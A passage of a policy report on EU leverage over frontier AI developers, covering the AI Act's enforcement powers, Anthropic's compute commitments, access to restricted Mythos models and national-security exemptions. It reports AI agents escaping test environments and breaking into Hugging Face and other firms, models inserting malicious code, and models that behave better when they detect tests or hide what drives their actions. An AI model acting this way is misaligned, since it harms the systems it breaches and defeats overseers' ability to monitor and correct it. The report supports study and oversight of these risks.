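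Meta went further with Llama, a family of models that it let others download and run. In July 2024 it said it would withhold an image-capable version from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the rights to its image-capable models, and the Llama 4 licence kept the exclusion in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models. Meta charged most users nothing for Llama, so E was close to zero and even a modest legal risk could outweigh it. The EU's market therefore gives it the least leverage over models that developers give away.

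None of these cases tests the Commission's powers under the AI Act, which began only in August 2026. The cases also do not show delays growing longer as models improved. Meta AI's eighteen-month delay began in 2023, while Sora's delay began at the end of 2024 and lasted less than three months. For most of these products, the companies eventually decided that having European customers was worth making limited changes.

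### Internal use and long-term commitments

A developer also gains from models it deploys only internally, where its staff use them to write code, run experiments and build the next generation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan. He means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. He adds that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Rijo reports that Anthropic says in its amended filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

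A company's internal research needs no European customers, and it competes with them for chips. Even if no American customer is waiting to buy the capacity, the company can use it for research, so A does not fall to zero. If better models are also better at research, each chip-hour becomes more valuable inside the company as capabilities rise. This is the most direct link here between premise 2 and capability. But the developer still has to pay for the research, and the money must eventually come from customers or from investors who expect customers later.

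At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments that it could not cancel. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, came to $895.4 billion. That total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

About $447.5 billion of the total falls due before 2031, according to Sacra. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than 1.5 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's income depends mostly on use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore strain its cash and increase the risk of default, according to the filing as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company in this position would find it hard to give up a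 tenth or more of its sales permanently.

Anthropic could manage without its European customers for a while, because investors had in effect funded it to do so. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the following twelve months. Europe's threat to close its market would therefore put more pressure on the company if it expected the closure to last for years.

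The commitments alone do not make Europe indispensable. Anthropic can pay its suppliers without selling to Europeans if customers elsewhere and its own researchers can use all the capacity. Europe gains leverage only if capacity grows faster than this other demand. That did not appear to be happening in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was renting extra chips at a premium. But much of the contracted capacity is for later years, and if it exceeds demand, leaving Europe could become more expensive even as the models improve. A shrinking gap between short-term and multi-year prices for computing would be an early sign of that change.

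## What the AI Office can find out about a model

The AI Office learns most of what it knows about a model from the developer, and very little before the model goes on sale. So the first premise, that regulators fall further behind as models improve, depends partly on how much important work happens before release.

### From training to release

During training, the developer knows far more than anyone outside. Its engineers have chosen the data, reserved the chips and tested intermediate versions. The AI Act requires only one notification at this stage. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Office cannot measure this itself. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The Office could infer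 from the size of a company's data centres that the company is able to train such a model, but not that it is doing so.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice must also give the Office a safety and security framework within about five weeks of that notification. The framework describes how the company will look for systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It does not describe what a particular model can do. Signatories also promise to run lighter tests at intervals during development, but they do not have to send each result to the Office.

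A developer can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. By the time customers do, the developer has records of what the model did on real work, including its mistakes, while the Office may know little more than that the model exists. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to write much of the code for a commercial product might count as essential, so companies and the Commission could disagree about whether the exemption applies.

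The Office learns much more at release. Signatories must give it a model report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The report covers the company's evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Under Article 53, providers must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training data, computing and energy use, but they only have to give it to the Office if asked. Once the model is on sale, officials can try it themselves, but the public version has safeguards, so using it does not reveal what the model could do without them.

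After release, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them two days to make a first report of serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't noticed.

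At every stage, then, the Office relies heavily on companies' descriptions of their own work. Three civil-society organisations, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, criticised this in an open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they noted that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations and called for the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing use and test results.

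### What the Office can demand

The Office can also act before a company reports anything. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must give the relevant facts and reasons. An alert can lead to a request for information, an evaluation or the classification of a model as one with systemic risk. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to seek information from a provider.

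Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research; and Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast on the Brussels Effect. Most work in universities, and all serve in a personal capacity. They have expertise that the Office would struggle to recruit, but no automatic access to a company's records.

A request for information can cover those records. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that an Article 91 request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can demand the report on an incident it has heard of, but to find out about others it must ask a broad question and trust the company to search thoroughly.

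Before it evaluates a model under Article 92, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can then test the model through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, or through other technical means. These tests can show whether a model will help with a cyberattack or whether its safeguards are easy to defeat. To find out what the model did inside the company last spring, the Office needs logs and documents, so model access alone would not have been enough to investigate the incidents that became its first enforcement test.

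### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models powered the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 30 July, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

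Commission officials said the next day that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official saying the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright law and supply summaries of their training data. These companies had not published sufficiently detailed summaries and had stayed out of the Office's informal talks on compliance. The Office sent separate requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release to developers of some of the most advanced models.

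The Commission did not publish the names of those who received the security requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some providers did not get one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Euronews also reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the Office had judged them insufficient and sent requests for information.

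In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the requests were "addressing issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She did not name the companies in that speech.

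Her remarks to the panel suggest that the problem extended beyond two companies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The targets included European, Australian and American sites. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had raised the same danger in her State of the Union address on 16 September. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she cited agents that had escaped or inserted malicious code as an early sign of worse to come.

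On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. The Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel contributed to the questions. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

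Virkkunen explained the reason to journalists in Lisbon, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests and reported incidents, but the Office lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

The voluntary briefings in July show that companies will share some information without a legal demand. The Office's dissatisfaction with the documents suggests that companies will not share everything it wants. It is unclear whether compulsory requests got better information, because the Commission has not published the answers. The Commission had also taken no public step beyond asking. Press reports in October called the requests an investigation, but in November Virkkunen said that investigations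 could still follow.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, makes a similar exception for "research, development or prototyping activities". On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for an unreleased model, even if the model breaks out of a test.

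The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The exemption protects research activity, and breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as research on a model. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, which suggests that at least some of what happens before release matters.

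The lawyers have the stronger argument when a model has not been offered to anyone outside the company. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into a server does not supply anything to a customer. The reference to development in Article 55 does not settle the matter, since it may cover only further work on models already on sale. The exception in Article 2(8), "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion", does not apply to an accidental escape, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system outside the laboratory.

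Under the lawyers' reading, the developer would still have to follow other laws. Article 2(8) requires exempt work to comply with other EU rules, and national laws against computer intrusion still apply. Breaking these laws could lead to penalties or compensation, but the AI Office would not receive a safety report under them.

The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale when it was tested, because the exemption covers only work before release. Anthropic's incidents involved several Claude models, so the strength of that position could differ between them. Whether an incident affected the EU also matters, at least on the Commission's reading, which may be one reason the Office asked about EU effects in November.

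The Commission may be able to get the information it wants without settling the dispute. Article 91 lets it request whatever it needs to assess compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe. If a company's test environment failed with an unreleased model, the failure is also evidence about how the company tests and secures the models it sells. Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. A fine for the escape itself would be much harder to defend in court.

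The dispute affects whether the EU loses influence as AI advances. If companies keep their best models in-house for longer, or use them mainly for their own research, the lawyers' reading would put a growing share of frontier work outside the Act. The Commission's reading would bring some of that work back under the Act, but only after something had gone wrong.

### The Office's staff

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit's size is the better guide to the Office's capacity to supervise frontier developers, since other units promote robotics, support innovation or work on AI in health care. The Commission added 38 people at the end of July, according to Financial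 Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. If all 38 were additional to the June figure, the Office would have about 180 staff.

If the AI Office divided forty safety specialists evenly among ten developers, four people would have to read each developer's model reports, follow up incidents, prepare requests and run evaluations. The Office can bring in outside experts and also gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no power to demand anything from developers, had tested Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026, when the Commission was still discussing access.

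Money need not prevent the AI Office from hiring specialists. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about as much as Anthropic spent on short-term computing every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. If Europe can recruit them, staffing gives little support to the strong form of the argument.

### Whether the gap will grow

If developers released models more often, the Office's findings would go out of date sooner. Suppose the Office needs eight weeks to evaluate a model. If a developer replaces its leading model every 26 weeks, the Office has findings on the current model for 18 of those weeks. If the developer replaces it every ten weeks, the Office has them for only two weeks.

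The gap may widen further if AI systems do more of the work of designing and testing their successors, as Anthropic expects. A company could then make several important advances between one model report and the next. Its staff might struggle to follow all of them, but they would at least have the records.

Tests may also become less informative. Developers and outside researchers have observed models recognising that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the Office could misjudge how it ordinarily behaves. The developer can compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use and examine the model's internal calculations, but an official with only API access cannot do either.

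The Office's November question about monitoring relates to the problem that *Europe 2031* placed in 2028. A common way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this works less well if that reasoning leaves out what drives the action. Even if developers lost as much insight as regulators, the Office would still be worse off, because the incident reports it receives from companies would leave out whatever the companies had missed.

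Some changes help the Office. Companies must now comply with its requests, and repeated requests would let it compare a company's answers over time and with its rivals' answers. Outside evaluators can find faults that a developer overlooked or chose not to emphasise, although they are less independent if the developer chooses them and decides what they see. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could alert it to events that a company has not reported. Von der Leyen has promised joint work with Canada, the UK and other partners on evaluating and verifying models, so the Office may not have to build every test itself.

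The Office almost certainly knew more about frontier developers in November 2026 than in May, even though the models had improved. This counts against the idea that better models automatically leave regulators with less information. But most of the gain came from new legal powers, which the EU can introduce only once, and the developers also learned more over the same months. The models of 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, particularly if the Office still learns of serious incidents from the press.

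## Who is allowed to test restricted models, and why

The UK's AISI has no legal power over developers, and the UK's market is smaller than the EU's. Yet in April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous for general sale. No EU body is known to have tested a Mythos model before September. This suggests, in reply to the argument from capabilities, that technical skill gets testers access whatever the size of their market. If so, a state without frontier developers could keep up with the best models by hiring good testers.

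### The Mythos models from April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and said the model could find software weaknesses better than most people can. It restricted access to organisations that would use the model to fix such weaknesses, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Those organisations were 12 American technology companies and about 40 others, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

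AISI also received the model and published its test results that month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

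Authorities in the EU mostly got talks with Anthropic rather than permission to test its model. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with the company. Anthropic explained how the model worked but did not let the BSI test it. By 11 May the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). These had not led to access either.

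OpenAI offered the Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Schaefer wrote that the company was already sharing it with the AI Office, governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. But LaCasse described talks about access in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, so it is unclear how soon anyone in Brussels could use it.

At the end of May, after EU officials had met Anthropic's managers in San Francisco, the company invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the invitation on 1 June. Kauno diena's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that the two sides had yet to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos.

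Then the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had not yet produced "effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

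| Body | Model | What it received | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Hands-on testing | April 2026 |
| Germany's BSI | Mythos Preview | Briefings | April 2026 |
| European Commission | Mythos Preview | Four or five meetings | By 11 May 2026 |
| European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | An offer of access, with briefings | May 2026 |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later flagship | Access of an unspecified kind | By 10 September 2026 |
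| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Hands-on testing | September 2026 |

The Commission's spokesperson mentioned ENISA's access to Astra when he announced the Mythos agreement, according to *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026). The Commission has not published the terms for either model, so ENISA may be allowed to use Mythos 5 only while Anthropic's staff watch or limit what it tries.

### Defending networks and judging risks

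An agency that defends networks uses the model to find flaws in its own software, then repairs them. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, Glasswing members may use Mythos only for defence. They found more than 10,000 critical flaws with it in one month. An agency that judges a model's risks instead tests it on a simulated network, tries to defeat its safeguards and compares the results with those of earlier models.

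AISI's test in April assessed risk, while the offers to the EU were mainly about defence. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wanted to make sure that European institutions and utilities were "properly defended". Anthropic made its offer to the cybersecurity agency, not the AI Office.

ENISA can still help the AI Office judge the model, and the Commission said in June that it expected to understand the risks better. Anthropic also lets Glasswing members share their findings with regulators. But the Office would not learn from a list of flaws in European software whether Mythos 5 tries to break out of test environments, which was its main question after the summer's incidents.

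The delay may have harmed Europe's understanding of the model more than its defences. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models. But Europe cannot learn how Mythos behaves by testing a weaker model.

### Why the UK came first

Expertise is the most common explanation. In April AISI had more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and £100 million of public money. It could pay more than usual civil-service rates. The AI Office had to follow rigid pay scales and hired so slowly that candidates took other jobs, according to The Decoder.

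AISI also had a record of testing at least 16 models, some before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" by comparison. He thought Anthropic might be trying to get the best testers while minimizing leaks and bureaucracy. A newcomer has trouble building such a record because it first needs access to models.

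OpenAI's offer is evidence against both explanations, at least for defensive access. OpenAI made it to the same Commission, with the same staff and short record, that Anthropic was keeping at a distance. LaCasse attributes the offer to competition, with OpenAI presenting itself as the alternative to a rival under pressure in Brussels. Rule-makers with a large market may therefore gain some access without a strong technical reputation, as long as developers compete for that market.

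There is less evidence that access depended on security clearance. Law's remark about leaks and the haggling over ENISA's systems both fit that explanation. But the BSI, which approves security products for classified German government information, got only briefings, while dozens of organisations outside government got the model. Anthropic has not publicly said that clearance decided who got access.

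A developer might also prefer a tester that cannot punish it, such as AISI, to the Commission, whose power to fine was due to begin in August. This could explain why Anthropic chose ENISA over the AI Office, since ENISA cannot fine model providers either. But Glasswing being a programme for cyber defence would explain that choice equally well. The BSI also got no further than the Commission, even though it does not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

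The Commission's coming powers may even have helped the EU get access. In May, its spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the powers took effect. ENISA received Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they took effect. But Anthropic had already made its offer in May, and American restrictions caused much of the delay, so the timing is weak evidence that the powers helped.

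The last explanation for AISI's access is the UK's close relationship with the US government. In May the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, on security grounds, but AISI had already tested it by then. The British and American institutes had worked together since at least 2024, and the US government may have been comfortable with an ally's testers seeing the model. If the UK's access depended on American approval, however, it would end when Washington changed its mind.

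### Mythos 5.1 and access that rests on goodwill

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web, the newspaper called this the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. AISI had kept its expertise and testing record since April and still had no power to punish anyone, so none of these can explain why its access changed.

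Washington's position is a better explanation. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners.

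Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The model came out on September 1, so either the order came earlier than reported or Anthropic acted before it had one. The British government pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the same week. So the restriction did not cover every leading model, unless the US government had already finished testing Astra.

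Greater American skill probably doesn't explain the difference. The US government's testing centre, long known as CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it had no permanent head in November. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also thinks AISI has more capacity overall. If access depended only on ability, the UK would have been ahead of the US.

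The policy changed again in October, when the White House dropped its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The US government therefore loosened its control within about six weeks of the Mythos 5.1 release, even though models were still improving.

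AISI had no legal right of access to Mythos 5.1, so it could only ask for it or wait to be offered it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, was more pessimistic, writing that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious" because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset.

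Compulsory testing might not have helped. The Commission had compulsory powers by September, and the EU did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Those powers apply only when a company offers a model in Europe, and Anthropic was offering this one only to Americans. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, had made the same point about Mythos Preview in April. A developer can keep its most capable model outside European law by restricting who may use it, and a foreign tester then needs the goodwill of both the developer and the developer's government.

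Foreign testing of restricted models seems to require American permission first, and technical skill then helps decide which foreign bodies a developer chooses. This weakens the argument that rule-makers without frontier developers can keep their influence through skill. Skill matters most for models that the US government is willing to share, and the models it most wants to hold back are likely to be the most dangerous. So far, though, foreign access has not steadily declined. British access fell in September and was apparently restored in October, while the EU went from briefings on Mythos Preview in the spring to hands-on use of Mythos 5 in the autumn.

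### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Even if AISI receives every model before release, it may miss the most important evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also do harm inside the developer long before release. The danger depends partly on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as employees.

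In September Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can mislead. They should neither hold equity in the developer nor depend on it financially or operationally. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. This is the gap in the first premise, although these evaluators work for private organisations, not regulators.

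Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was hard to reconcile with the independence criterion. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind in an open letter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

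Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, goes much further. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

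On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers in Brussels can therefore see METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

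OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

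Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

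### Whether a European body could take part

European organisations already test restricted models, if private ones count. Apollo and Faculty began in London, and Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel, but nothing in the published terms suggests that he could pass OpenAI's confidential information to the Commission.

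A public authority would find it harder to be chosen as an evaluator. Anthropic's criteria do not exclude one, and the AI Office would easily meet the financial independence requirement. But developers choose their evaluators, and they would have little reason to choose a regulator that could use its findings to fine them. Their employees might also speak less freely to a regulator. Developers could accept AISI more easily, since it has the expertise and cannot punish anyone, but after September a developer might well ask Washington first.

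Money is a smaller obstacle. If each of Apollo's six staff cost $500,000 a year, a four-month assessment would cost about $1 million in salaries. The EU could pay a European nonprofit to build a similar team. The nonprofit would have no power to fine anyone, but it would still need a developer willing to give it access.

The AI Office can also try to get the evidence without sending anyone. If it needed the redacted material to assess whether Anthropic was complying with the AI Act, it could send the company a request for information. METR's agreement limits what METR may publish and would not prevent this. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would carry less weight against such a request, because the Commission must keep trade secrets confidential.

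## National-security exemptions in European and international AI law

The AI Act does not restrict how armies and intelligence services use AI, and European governments wanted this exemption. Under the third premise, the exemption covers a growing share of important AI work. How much it can cover depends on its wording, which excludes certain AI systems from the Act but does not mention the models inside them.

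### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act limits the Act's scope in three ways. The first keeps the Act out of areas where the EU has no authority to legislate, and preserves member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. For example, an American company could run an intelligence-analysis system in Virginia and send the results to a European army without coming under the Act.

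The words "where and in so far" mean that the Act can cover a system when one customer uses it but not when another does. Selling, supplying and using are separate events, so an army's use of a system can be exempt even if the sale was not. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so the army does not need to adapt the product to qualify. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that gathers intelligence for a state can be exempt, and a defence ministry is not automatically exempt.

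The word "exclusively" limits the exemption most. Under *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, a supplier that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. If an army lends a military system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses the system that way must make sure it complies. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that sells software for identifying people at a distance to both police forces and security agencies. The company must comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency's own use of the software for national security remains exempt.

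The recital bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, it also cites public international law as a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

Governments cannot classify any activity they choose as national security. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Under the Commission's guidelines, road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. The AI Act still covers ordinary police work and the activities of EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex, which deal with policing and borders.

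The exclusion in paragraph 3 refers only to AI systems, not models, which could matter a great deal to frontier developers. Paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article, which deal with research and testing, refer to "AI systems or AI models". A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Articles 53 and 55 impose duties on providers of models, so on a literal reading a developer would have those duties even if all its customers were armies. Governments could reply that the first part of paragraph 3 protects their national-security powers from the whole Act, including its rules for models.

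### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The convention imposes obligations on states, which then decide how to deal with companies. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes exemptions for activities that protect a state's national-security interests, for national defence and for some research and development.

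The national-security exemption in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is looser than the AI Act's in one respect, since an activity only has to be "related to" protecting national-security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption". However, a state "is not required" to apply the Convention to such activities but may choose to. According to the explanatory report, the Convention also still covers a dual-use system insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security.

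Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including the European Convention on Human Rights. If an intelligence service's use of AI interferes with someone's rights, the interference must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. During the negotiations, the civil-society organisation ECNL (2023) argued against any blanket exemption, pointing out that similar treaties let states restrict rights for national security only under conditions like these.

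The negotiators included the Council of Europe's member states, the European Commission on behalf of the EU, and 11 other states, among them the US, Israel and Japan. Another 68 representatives came from civil society and industry. The explanatory report does not identify the governments that asked for the national-security exemption. It does explain that the wording of the defence exemption comes from the Council's founding statute. That statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, so the defence exemption did not require US pressure.

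According to an EU proposal published by EU Monitor, the AI Act will be the main law implementing the Convention within the EU. The Convention therefore does little to fill the gap that Article 2(3) leaves.

The evidence on who wanted the AI Act's exclusion is clearer. ECNL (2022) quotes a compromise text that Slovenia drafted while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The text justified excluding military purposes on much the same grounds as the final recital. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the final wording to 2021, when member states tried to add an almost identical exclusion to a proposed law on electronic privacy. She describes that attempt as a response to a court defeat the year before.

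### The rulings on data retention

In October 2020 the CJEU ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to store data about their customers' communications or pass it to the authorities. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. Eight EU governments and the UK argued that the EU's directive on electronic privacy did not apply, because the laws protected national security.

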